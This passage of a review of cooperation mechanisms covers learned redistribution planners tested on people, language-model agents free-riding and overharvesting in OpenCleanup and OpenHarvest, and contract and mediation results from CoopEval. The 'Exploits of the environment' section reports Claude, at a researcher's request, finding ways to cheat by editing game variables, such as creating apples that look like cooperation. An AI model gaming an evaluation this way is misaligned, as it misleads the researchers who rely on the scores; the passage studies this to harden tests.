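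The simulated players again imitated people, this time from several hundred earlier games. The planner learned to maximise the total that these players kept over 40 rounds. The researchers then tested it on 640 new people in 160 groups, with 40 groups for each of four mechanisms. The other three were the equal rule, which splits the pool evenly; the proportional rule, which divides it in proportion to what each player returned in the last round; and the mixed rule, which averages the two.

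| Mechanism | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Learned planner | 65% | 55% |

(The paper's wording makes the last figure 55% of the surviving games. With 40 games per mechanism, it works out to a whole number only as a share of all games.)

Players under the learned planner kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, the best of the three baselines, and the gains were more evenly spread. Under the proportional rule, a player who returns nothing receives nothing in the next round, and so can never return anything again. The learned planner usually shut defectors out for one to five rounds and then readmitted them with a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller.

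Koster and colleagues turned this behaviour into a formula that is easy to follow. It mixes the equal and proportional rules, giving the equal rule a weight of $w = (R/200)^{22}$, where $R$ is the size of the pool. The weight is 1 when the pool is full, 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180, so the formula is almost purely proportional until the pool has nearly recovered. In a second experiment, groups under this formula kept about as much as groups under the learned planner, and the amounts were more equal across group members.

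The simulated players had predicted that result without training data from games under the formula, which is the best evidence in these studies that imitation can predict how people respond to a new mechanism. Their successful prediction for the learned planner is weaker evidence, because the training data included 234 games under an early version of that planner, according to the study's preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024).

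A retrained planner later earned people more than the formula did, but they preferred the formula and rated it fairer and easier to understand. The researchers had explained how the formula worked but had described only the planner's aim, so people may have preferred the formula partly because it had been explained to them.

In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. The amount they kept rose from the first game to the third under the retrained planner and fell under the proportional rule. Experience with the planner made it more effective, in contrast to IQ-Flow's late instability in Cleanup.

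### A planner that recommends links

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) changed who interacted with whom but not the payoffs. Sixteen people played on a network. In each of 15 rounds, each person either defected or paid 0.05 per neighbour to give every neighbour 0.10. A planner then recommended links to make or break. People could refuse these recommendations, whereas the recipients of LIO's incentives cannot refuse them.

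The simulated players were simple bots whose chance of cooperating depended on how many neighbours they had, the number and share of those neighbours who cooperated, and a randomly drawn disposition. The researchers fitted this formula to people's choices in the comparison groups, then tested the trained planner on new people. Across all the groups, cooperation started at 69.5%.

| Planner | People | Cooperation in round 15 |
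|---|---|---|
| None (fixed links) | 176 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 208 | 57.0% |
| Hand-written rule that clusters cooperators | 176 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 208 | 77.7% |

The learned planner moved defectors into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, rather than isolating them. A simple hand-written version of this strategy worked equally well with another 224 people. Cooperation declined under a planner that produced a similar number of links without regard to who cooperated, so the number of links alone doesn't explain the result.

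The gap between the learned planner and the clustering rule may be less meaningful than it looks. The clustering rule came from *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), in which bots changed the links between people using only local knowledge. In that experiment, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%, about the level that the learned planner reached. The set-ups differ, but a hand-written rule can evidently do much better than the baseline did here.

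Under the learned planner, defectors kept earning more than cooperators. An agent that learned only from its own payoffs would have had good reason to defect, yet people cooperated more as the game went on. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity played a part. The bots could reproduce some of this because their formula includes the neighbours' choices but not payoffs. A planner trained on selfish learners would probably not have found the same strategy.

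### Imitated and self-interested players

All three mechanism studies used reinforcement learning to train the planner on simulated players built from human data. Researchers trained LIO, MetaGrad and IQ-Flow on self-interested reinforcement learners instead. The success of the human experiments therefore supports training a mechanism on good imitations of the people it will be used on, but it is not evidence that self-interested learners are good imitations.

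Koster and colleagues (2022) tested that directly. They trained a second redistribution mechanism on "rational" players, whose contributions were not based on human data. After each round, a rational player adjusted its contribution in whichever direction would have increased its own return if the others' contributions had stayed the same. Then 736 people played under both mechanisms.

Overall, 57.2% preferred the mechanism trained on imitations of people. When endowments were unequal, the mechanism trained on rational players paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the poorer players. When endowments were equal, the two mechanisms did about equally well, and the one trained on imitations received 47.9% of votes.

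Self-interested learners were thus an adequate substitute for people only when all the players were in the same position. This result comes from a single comparison in a small game. It may understate the harm from having no human data, because the rational players still voted by the rule derived from people. The comparison also doesn't show whether the mechanism trained on rational players would have beaten the hand-written rules. If it would have, training on self-interested learners could still be worthwhile.

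In Cleanup, one agent has an advantage over another as soon as one is at the river and the other is in the orchard. If the redistribution game is a guide, mechanisms trained on selfish learners may transfer worst in these unequal situations, where they are needed most. Imitating people would be much harder in Cleanup than in the simpler games, because a simulated player would have to reproduce movement, aim and timing instead of one number per round. However, the human Clean Up experiment produced 336 episodes, which might be enough for a first attempt.

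When an AI agent does not exist yet, a designer has no behaviour to imitate and has to assume a rule instead. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), for example, a planner allocates resources to simulated players that follow an evolutionary rule. The mechanism's success then depends on whether the real agents behave like the assumed ones. Once an agent exists, its developer can record thousands of its games far more cheaply than Koster and colleagues could recruit people, and train the mechanism on the recordings. The developer would need new recordings whenever a new version of the agent behaved differently.

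## Language-model agents in Cleanup and Harvest

In a language-model agent, a large language model either chooses each action or writes a program that does so. The agent can read the rules of a game before it plays, so it skips much of what a small network needs millions of steps to learn. Researchers have tested these agents in Cleanup and Harvest without any added incentive, which gives a baseline for measuring whether an incentive helps. In Cleanup, the agents soon start cleaning the river, but over repeated rounds many leave the work to others. In Harvest, they eat all the apples in the orchard.

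### Early agents in Commons Harvest

In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) placed three agents in Melting Pot's Commons Harvest, on a map with six apple trees. GPT-4 chose the actions, and GPT-3.5 handled most other tasks, such as planning and reflecting on memories. The models had trouble reading the map as a grid of symbols, so the researchers gave each agent a description in words with coordinates. They told the agents that apples grow back only near other apples, but not how best to harvest them.

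Some groups received an instruction to cooperate, some an instruction to be selfish, and some neither. Over ten simulations of each kind, the groups without an instruction earned the most and those told to cooperate earned the least. The cooperative agents rarely fired at anyone. The models seemed to equate cooperation with not attacking, even though firing is the only way to stop a player that overharvests. The instructions barely changed how often an agent moved towards the last apple on a tree, so an agent could avoid attacking its partners and still destroy the trees. When three agents shared a single tree, the cooperative ones kept it alive slightly longer than the others but earned no more.

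In another test, the researchers told all three agents that one of them, Pedro, was selfish. The other two then aimed 86% of their attacks at Pedro. The models could act on information about a free-rider when the researchers gave it to them. Later experiments use much more capable models and leave the agents to work out who is doing what.

### The hidden rules of OpenSocialJax

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues tested eight recent models in OpenSocialJax. Its two games, OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest, keep the basic dilemmas but hide some of the rules, so a model trained on text about Cleanup still has to learn how OpenCleanup works.

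In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colours and three shades. An agent makes a cleaning tool by picking up two base tools in the right order. There are four kinds of base tool and an agent can pick up the same kind twice, which gives 16 possible ordered pairs. Five of the pairs each clear light waste of one colour. One pair turns medium waste of any colour into light waste, another turns dark waste into medium, and the remaining nine do nothing. The game assigns the seven effects to pairs at random, so there are 16 × 15 × … × 10 = 57,657,600 possible rule sets.

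In OpenHarvest, apples come in five colours and go from unripe to ripe to overripe. For each colour, the game hides how many points an apple is worth at each stage and how quickly the tree regrows. That makes ten hidden orderings with six possibilities each, or $6^{10}$ = 60,466,176 rule sets. In one episode, a cyan apple was worth 1 point when unripe, 0.25 when ripe and 0.5 when overripe, so an agent that waited for ripe fruit lost three quarters of the value.

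Five agents play an episode of five trials, each lasting up to 400 steps. The map and the hidden rules stay the same throughout, so agents can use what they learned in earlier trials. The software keeps a factual record for each agent, such as what its shots did to the waste. The agent also writes notes, which it condenses into a short list of lessons after each trial. Its neural network never changes, so it learns only through these records and notes. The agents cannot talk to each other or see each other's scores.

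The prompt explains to agents in OpenCleanup that apples grow only while the river is clean enough, and to agents in OpenHarvest that a patch eaten bare produces nothing for the rest of the trial. It also tells each agent that only the apples it eats count towards its score. The experiment therefore assumes self-interest, as does training agents on individual rewards, and the results provide little evidence about how the models would behave with a different goal.

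### How the cleaning fell to fewer agents

When each team consisted of five copies of the same model, Claude Opus 5.5 earned the highest return in both games. Almost every model did better in the second trial of OpenCleanup than in the first. Most teams spent a quarter to a third of the first trial testing tools, and they learned nearly all their recipes by the end of the second. The table gives averages for four of the eight models.

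| Model | Step of first cleared cell, trial 1 | Trials 2–5 | Step of first apple eaten, trial 1 | Trials 2–5 | Cells cleared or lightened in first 50 steps, trials 2–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 16 | 157 | 47 | 37 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 58 | 11 | 145 | 74 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59 | 17 | 170 | 75 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 324 | 63 | 390 | 257 | 8 |

For several models, the improvement did not last. The effective number of cleaners fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest, whose agents were still learning to make the tools. Among the other models, fewer agents came to do most of the cleaning. Total cleaning and returns stayed high with Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, so their agents had probably divided the labour. One Claude agent noted which partners were lightening dark waste and decided to clear the light waste they left behind. With GPT-6-Sol,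 GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, both cleaning and returns fell, which suggests free-riding.

The notes from one GPT-6-Luna team show how an agent can come to free-ride. In the second trial, agent A ate 39 apples without entering the river. It had seen others clear 25 cells and concluded, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Agent C cleared 49 cells in the same trial, spent 114 steps in or beside the river and ate nothing. C wrote that it still didn't know how clean the river had to be. Since no agent sees the others' scores, C also couldn't tell how much A had gained from its work. Guo and colleagues suggest that free-riders make a related mistake, because an agent that sees only its own apples may credit them to its harvesting and overlook the cleaning that made them grow.

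A GPT-6-Sol agent ate 10 apples in the first trial and 15 in the second without clearing a single cell. It noted that it should let three of its partners clean because their tools worked well together. In the third trial, it planned to go to the orchard early and check the river only if apples stopped growing. By step 116, it could see no apples, and all four other agents were in the orchard too. It then set off for the river.

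These notes reveal more about an agent's reasons than the weights of a trained network do, but they don't always match what the agent does next. One GLM-5.3-Flash agent planned to make a cleaning tool quickly and clear a stretch of river, but cleared nothing in the next trial.

### Why every orchard ran out

No team kept the orchard alive for a full trial of OpenHarvest. Most models stripped it early in every trial and did only slightly better than a scripted agent that eats apples as fast as it can. Claude Opus 5.5 kept it alive much longer and had the highest return by a wide margin, but most of that margin was not due to restraint. Dividing each model's return by its points per apple gives a rough estimate of how many apples each agent ate.

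| Model | Return per agent | Points per apple | Apples per agent (estimate) | Share eaten at the best-paying stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 16.1 | 72% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 | 14.0 | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 0.69 | 13.5 | 46% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 8.9 | 0.66 | 13.5 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.9 | 0.62 | 14.4 | 37% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 0.63 | 13.7 | 37% |
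| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.4 | 0.61 | 13.8 | 37% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 0.61 | 13.6 | 35% |

Claude's return was about 50% higher than the average of the other seven models, but its agents ate only about 17% more apples. The rest of the lead came from picking apples at the right stage. The other models' agents had learned a similar share of the payoffs by the end, between 63% and 78%, but ate many apples too early. A player competing for a shared tree has good reason to pick early, since a partner may take the apple first. Picking at the right time may therefore take some restraint as well as skill, but it doesn't keep a patch from running out.

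Claude's orchards lasted longest in the second trial and, on average, didn't last as long in each team's later trials. After the first trial, one agent drew the right lesson from a dead patch: "Never take the last 3 of a patch." From the third trial on, nearly all the Claude agents concluded that holding back didn't benefit them, because others took the apples they had spared. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do."

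The other agents were copies of the same model running on the same prompt, but the prompt did not include this information. An agent that knew it might have expected the others to reason as it did, and to hold back if it held back.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) summarises GovSim, a 2024 test in which language models share resources such as a fishery or a pasture. Only a small fraction of the models kept the resource going, and most of the failures came from not thinking through the long-term effects of taking too much. The Claude agents in OpenHarvest understood that sparing apples would make the patch regrow, but they stopped sparing them because they correctly predicted that somebody else would eat the apples first, a problem that better reasoning about the orchard would not have solved. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) treats a similar case, in which four language-model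 agents overdraw a shared energy reserve, as a coordination failure.

### One cooperator in a mixed team

Guo and colleagues also put Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and three open-source models (Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash) in the same game. In OpenCleanup, Claude kept cleaning, and its share of the team's cleaning grew over the trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. Claude's agent recorded that one partner never cleaned, but it kept clearing waste.

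The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. Claude earned far less in the mixed team than among copies of itself, while the models that cleaned least gained the most. A company choosing a model for its own benefit would have reason to prefer one of the free-riders, at least as long as someone else deployed a model that cleaned.

In OpenHarvest, Claude lost its advantage. The mixed team emptied the orchard about as fast as the other models' teams did, and Claude's return fell to their level. Claude wrote in one of its notes that rivals stripped every patch within about 50 to 65 steps and that "Apples held back mostly go to others." It still picked apples at their most valuable stage, but no longer left any to regrow.

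The contrast follows from the two kinds of resource. An agent that cleans adds to a public good, and free-riders cannot undo the cleaning just by eating the apples that result. In a common-pool resource, other agents can take whatever one agent leaves. The mixed team in OpenHarvest is the reverse of a case in *SocialJax*, where a single defector badly hurt the cooperators on the open map of Commons Harvest.

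### Checking the dilemma with prompted roles

To test whether a conflict of interest caused the agents' failure, Guo and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram for each game. They used GPT-6-Luna for all five agents and added one paragraph to the prompt. Cooperators were told that they cared about the whole group and were willing to give up some of their own apples for it, while defectors were told that they cared only about their own score. The defector's prompt did not forbid cleaning, and no agent knew the others' roles. They tested every mix from zero to five cooperators, with three seeds for each.

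Both games qualified as dilemmas. In OpenHarvest, a defector earned more than a cooperator however many others cooperated, so both fear and greed were motives to defect. The Claude agents' conclusion that restraint wasn't worthwhile was therefore probably right for an agent that cares only about its own score. In OpenCleanup, greed was a motive but fear was not, because a lone cooperator did better than agents in a group where everyone defected. Trained agents and people have shown the same pattern in Clean Up.

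This method is quick because it doesn't require training a cooperative policy, but it depends on how the model interprets a prompt to cooperate. Mosquera and colleagues' cooperative agents earned less than their selfish ones, so a diagram based on those prompts could have failed the first condition for a dilemma even if the game was one. GPT-6-Luna's cooperators met that condition. However, they were among the weaker harvesters in the main experiment, and a diagram with Claude Opus 5.5 in both roles might have a different shape.

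Three seeds are enough to support only some of the findings. Each seed fixes one map and one set of rules, and all the models played the same three. All 120 trials of OpenHarvest (eight models, three seeds and five trials each) ended with an empty orchard, so that result is unlikely to be bad luck with one team. The fall in Claude's orchard lifetime after the second trial is based on only three teams, and the mixed-team results are based on three episodes per game. The difference between returns of 8.9 and 9.3 means little.

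The models also ran with different settings. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for instance, played with its reasoning mode off because it tended to overthink, while Claude used a medium level of reasoning. Guo and colleagues ranked the models under these settings, and other settings could change the ranking.

The ban on communication may matter even more. If the five agents could talk, they could agree on a cleaning rota or on how many apples to leave in each patch. *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark that uses simpler games, found that contracts and mediators were the most effective ways to get capable models to cooperate. OpenSocialJax tests how agents behave when they have to infer each other's intentions from a limited view of the map.

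### One program for all the agents

A language model can also write the agents' behaviour in advance. In *Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Gallego (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for a Python program that all ten agents in a game would run. The program has access to the whole map and receives the agent's number, which lets it give different agents different jobs. The model revised the program three times, each time after receiving feedback from a test.

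In one condition, the feedback was the program's code and the average reward per agent. In the other, it also included collective return, equality, sustainability and peace, with a short definition of each. The model's task in both conditions was to maximise the average reward. The table shows averages over three runs in Cleanup and Gathering, the apple game with a tagging beam.

| Game and model | Collective return per step, reward only | With social metrics | Equality, reward only | With social metrics |
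|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Sonnet | 1.14 | 1.37 | −0.47 | 0.09 |
| Cleanup, Gemini | 1.79 | 2.75 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Gathering, Sonnet | 3.47 | 3.53 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Gathering, Gemini | 4.58 | 4.59 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The extra feedback raised Gemini's collective return in Cleanup by 54% and Sonnet's by 20%, but made almost no difference in Gathering. Collective return per step is just the average reward rescaled, so the model already had that information in both conditions. Any real benefit must have come from the other three metrics or the definitions.

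The programs suggest how adding social metrics to the feedback might help. In Cleanup, one program written with reward-only feedback let only four of the ten agents clean, each starting when waste reached a fixed level. A program written with the social metrics sent more agents to the river as it got dirtier, up to seven of the ten, and moved them to where each shot would clear the most waste. In Gathering, a program from the reward-only condition included code for chasing and shooting other agents, although all the agents ran the same program and had nothing to gain as a group from attacking one another.

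The size of the effect is uncertain because each condition had only three runs. Gemini's returns in Cleanup overlapped a good deal, ranging from 1.16 to 2.57 with reward only and from 1.44 to 3.49 with the metrics. Revision itself had a clearer effect for Sonnet, whose first drafts averaged −1.01 because agents lost more by firing beams than they gained from apples.

### Exploits of the environment

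Gallego then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat. The software gave each program the live game instead of a read-only copy. Its safety check blocked dangerous operations such as opening files, but let programs change the game's variables. Claude found five exploits. In each test, one agent in Cleanup cheated while the other nine ran either a simple program that only collects apples or an optimised one that also cleans.

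| What the cheating agent does | Its return among simple collectors | Its return among optimised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plays normally | 17 | 104 |
| Moves itself straight onto apples | 34 | 1,000 |
| Disables the other agents | 103 | 103 |
| Deletes the waste | 765 | 765 |
| Creates apples | 999 | 999 |
| Combines exploits | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Jumping onto apples works much better when the other agents clean the river, because there are more apples. A cheater gains nothing by disabling those agents, because the river then fills with waste.

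Creating apples is the most worrying exploit for anyone who uses these games as tests, because it also benefits the other agents. With simple collectors as partners, it raised collective return per step to 5.99, higher than any honest program achieved. A researcher who looked only at the usual metrics would mistake it for outstanding cooperation. Claude found these exploits because Gallego asked for them, so they are evidence that a model can cheat in these ways, but not of how often it would do so unprompted. Giving programs a read-only copy of the game would stop them from altering the game itself.

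### Automating the search for better programs

In the follow-up paper from May 2026, Gallego had Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent, improve the set-up around the program-writing model. Claude could rewrite the instructions, the feedback and the library of helper functions, and change the number of revisions, but it could not change the game or the scoring. It kept an edit only if the resulting program scored higher on new seeds. Average collective return in Cleanup rose from 1.93 to 3.20 with Gemini writing the programs, and from 0.86 to 3.12 with Sonnet. Gallego inspected the final set-ups and found no attempts to game the score.

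Claude added a way to share the cleaning among agents in all four Cleanup runs where the goal was to raise the return of the worst-off agent, but in none of the four where the goal was the highest collective return. Its instructions mentioned assigning roles, but not rotating them.

One set of instructions that Claude wrote suggests a rota in which agent $i$ cleans at step $t$ if

$$(i + \lfloor t/50 \rfloor) \bmod 10 < 3.$$

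Agents 0, 1 and 2 clean for the first 50 steps. Agent 9 then replaces agent 2, and another agent replaces one of the cleaners every 50 steps after that. Over 1,000 steps, each of the ten agents cleans for 300 steps.

Aiming for fairness barely lowered collective return with Gemini but lowered it from 3.12 to 2.57 with Sonnet, probably because rotating roles were harder for Sonnet to program. The smaller Gemma 4 26B did better with the fairness goal, reaching 1.71 compared with 0.87 without it, though Gallego ran each condition only once. Rotating roles may be easier for a weak model than working out the most efficient division of labour.

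### Programs with separate owners

In practice, the agents in a group would often have different owners, each free to choose a program. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied that case in games without a map, where each player cooperates or defects in each of 20 rounds. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write thousands of strategies, half with instructions to serve the group and half to be selfish.

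A further simulation had 512 users, each with a model and one of the two attitudes. Users compared results with each other and tended to copy those who had earned more. In larger groups, the population ended up mostly selfish, and everyone did badly.

The payoffs in their public goods game help explain why group size matters. Each player can keep 1 or contribute it, and the game doubles all contributions and splits them equally. In a group of four, a contributor gets back 0.5 of its own contribution and loses 0.5. In a group of 64, it gets back about 0.03 and loses about 0.97. A user who switches to a selfish program therefore gains nearly twice as much in the larger group, and others then have a reason to do the same. The same incentive would apply to Gallego's rotas if each agent's owner could edit that agent's copy of the program.

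### How the failures compare with those of trained agents

Free-riding in OpenCleanup looks much like free-riding among trained agents. The GPT-6-Sol agent planned to check the river only if apples stopped growing, which matches what selfish agents did in the 2025 study of self-interest levels.

However, small networks and language models behave very differently without an added incentive. In *SocialJax*, agents trained on their own rewards collected no apples in Clean Up. Language-model teams in OpenCleanup grew some apples without any incentive, and from the second trial on, most were cleaning within 25 steps. An incentive that helps small networks mainly by teaching them that cleaning is useful would therefore help language-model agents less. An incentive for these agents would need to keep them cleaning after they notice that others will do it, so a test has to run for several trials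 and report each one separately.

Trained agents also deplete the orchard. On the open map of Commons Harvest, selfish agents in *SocialJax* collected 67, compared with 420 for agents that shared their rewards equally. Some trained agents later recover by shooting each other often enough for the apples to regrow, which Wu describes as excluding rivals rather than voluntary restraint. Language-model agents have a similar beam, but a Claude agent in a mixed team wrote that hitting the worst offender once or twice had not stopped it. Five trials may be too few for these agents to discover that frequent shooting lets the apples regrow, since the trained agents needed well over a thousand episodes. A hit in OpenHarvest also removes an agent for only 12 steps, about half as long as in the game where the trained agents recovered.

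The Claude agents learned restraint in one trial and had mostly abandoned it by the third, whereas trained agents drift into overharvesting over hundreds of episodes. The Claude agents abandoned restraint after predicting what their partners would do, and ordinary reinforcement learners don't make such predictions explicitly. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help the group. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* reports that in public goods games that allow punishment, reasoning models free-ride more and are less willing to pay to punish others.

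Language-model agents learn quickly from notes, which is a practical problem for incentive mechanisms tested on small networks. LIO and MetaGrad calculate how an incentive will change a recipient's network, but in OpenSocialJax the network stays fixed and only the text changes. IQ-Flow needs only records of behaviour, but it learned from thousands of episodes, and these agents settle into free-riding within two or three trials. A designer would have to start with an incentive that already works, or learn to adjust it from very little experience.

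Return is also harder to interpret for language-model agents because hidden rules reward skill as well as cooperation. In OpenHarvest, an incentive that led agents to pick apples at the best stage could raise return considerably without saving any patches. To detect this, researchers would need to report how many apples agents ate and how long the orchard lasted, along with the points.

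## Incentive mechanisms tested on language-model agents

Researchers have tested incentives on language-model agents mostly in games whose payoffs fit in a table. An agent in such a game can read the exact payoff of each choice, so poor exploration cannot explain defection. *CoopEval*, the widest comparison, tested six models in four dilemmas under several mechanisms.

### Four dilemmas and four kinds of mechanism

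- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.
- In the public goods game, each of three players keeps 1 point or contributes it. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and splits them equally, so a contributor gets back half of its own point.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets 2 more than that number, and the other player gets 2 less than it. Undercutting a matching partner by 1 gains a point, so rational players end up at 2.
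- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. Both get 10 if the first invests and the second shares. If the second keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets 0. If neither cooperates, each gets 4.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels so that the model could not simply recall a textbook answer. The models played in mixed groups, with three runs of each combination.

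They compared the plain games with four kinds of mechanism:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players get new partners every round but see how those partners behaved recently. An extended version also shows how the partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation: a player can let a mediator choose for it. Everyone knows the mediator's rules in advance, such as "cooperate if everybody delegates, otherwise defect".
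- Contracts: players agree on payments to each other that depend on what they do.

None of these mechanisms adds points from outside, whereas a central designer's bonus does. Contracts move points between players, so the group's average rises only if the players cooperate more.

### How agents propose and accept a contract

Before the game, each agent proposes a contract and then votes for every proposal it approves of. The proposal with the most votes takes effect only if every agent accepts it. Agents choose a mediator by the same voting method, and then each decides whether to delegate to it.

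A good contract for the prisoner's dilemma is simple. Suppose every player who cooperates collects 1.5 points from the other player.

| Your payoff under the contract | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 1.5 |
| You defect | 1.5 | 1 |

Cooperating now gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. If both cooperate, their payments to each other cancel out. Any payment above 1 is enough to make cooperating the better choice, as with a designer's bonus.

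Recipients of incentives from LIO, MetaGrad or IQ-Flow have no such vote. An exception among the gridworld experiments is *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), in which reinforcement learners propose contracts in Cleanup, such as a fixed payment for each polluted square another agent cleans, and any agent can veto the proposal. With a training procedure designed for contracts, these agents did about as well as or better than a single controller in charge of everyone.

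The right to refuse side payments may matter more for agents that reason. As *CoopEval* notes, Jackson and Wilkie showed in 2005 that side payments do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each player commits to them without the other's consent. LIO agents also reward each other without consent, yet Yang and colleagues proved that two of them reach mutual cooperation. The results are compatible because LIO agents adjust their offers in small steps, while Jackson and Wilkie's players foresee how each offer will change the game. A language model that thinks ahead about offers is more like Jackson and Wilkie's players, so the LIO proof may not apply to it.

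The language models were fairly good at writing contracts. In the public goods game, 94% of their proposals would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting no matter what the others did, compared with 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, the figure was between 50% and 67% for every model except Claude, which reached 83%. The group needs only one good proposal, so weaker models benefited from contracts that stronger ones wrote.

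Contracts can also leave a player worse off. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point that everyone gets if all defect. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. The group's average of 1.44 does not show Claude's loss. Claude's figure has a margin of error of ±0.62, so one bad run could explain the loss.

### The results game by game

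*CoopEval* reports average welfare on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The other columns of this table show the average payoffs in each game, rescaled the same way.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, extended | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
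| Reputation, basic | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it used reasoning. Contracts had the highest average, but repetition and mediation both beat them in the trust game, so the ranking of mechanisms changed between games even with the same agents.

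The trust game's score measures only how often the first player invests, because an investment raises the pair's total from 8 to 20 whether or not the second player shares. A pair in which one player always invests and the other always keeps the proceeds would score a perfect 1.

Contracts had their largest lead in the public goods game, which is the most like Cleanup because players can free-ride on several others at once. A player who withholds its contribution to punish one free-rider also hurts the third player, whereas a contract can charge only the free-rider.

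### What the theorem guarantees

*CoopEval* includes a theorem about any game that has a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only its own choice, and another outcome that every player prefers. With mediation or contracts, rational players can reach the better outcome in equilibrium. They can also do so with repetition or extended reputation if another round is likely enough.

The equilibrium in the theorem is subgame perfect, meaning it relies only on threats that the players would have reason to carry out. For basic reputation, and for the three-round memory that the models had, the proof establishes only a Nash equilibrium, which can rest on empty threats.

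The proof for each mechanism has the same core idea, which is that everyone cooperates until somebody deviates, and then all the players switch to the worse equilibrium. Under repetition, a player who defects in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 point immediately and then loses 1 point in each later round. The next three rounds take place with probabilities of 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, so the expected loss is 1.95 points, nearly twice the gain, even if the partner forgets the defection after that.

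The same calculation for the other games shows how strong the deterrent is in each.

| Game | Gain from defecting once | Expected loss over three rounds | Loss divided by gain | Score under repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller's dilemma | 1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.36 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0.77 |
| Public goods | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.95 | 0.33 |
| Trust game (second player) | 10 | 11.7 | 1.2 | 0.89 |

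The trust game had the highest score even though its deterrent was the weakest. The traveller's dilemma had the strongest deterrent but one of the lowest scores, so the strength of the deterrent did not decide the outcome.

The results for reputation also departed from the theory. The extended version has the stronger guarantee but scored lower, perhaps because the models handled the longer history badly. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, lowering the probability of another round tended to increase cooperation under reputation, even though it gives players less reason to protect their reputations. Models also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

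A designer can use the theorem to discard mechanisms under which cooperation is impossible. Every mechanism in the table passes that test in some form, but their average scores range from 0.23 to 0.80. The theorem does not rule out bad outcomes, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

### Selection among models

*CoopEval* also asked what would happen if users switched to whichever model earned the most. Replicator dynamics simulate this with a population in which models that earn more than average become more common and those that earn less become rarer. The population began with equal shares of the six models and went through 1,000 steps. Average welfare rose to 0.99 under repetition and to 1.00 under mediation and contracts, but fell to 0.02 without a mechanism. (The method does not work for reputation, where partners change every round.)

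No model learned during this process. Part of the improvement came from the decline of weaker models, such as GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. The gap between contracts and repetition, 0.21 in the mixed population, also disappeared. The advantage of contracts therefore depended on which agents were playing, and a comparison of mechanisms on one set of agents may not hold for more capable agents.

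Repetition may also work less well in larger groups. In Willis and colleagues' simulation of hundreds of users, players also met repeatedly and could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round. Welfare in the public goods game ended 65% of the way from the worst possible level to the best in groups of four, but only 4% of the way in groups of 64. The games in *CoopEval* have only two or three players, who can see exactly who defected.

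### Mechanisms described in a prompt

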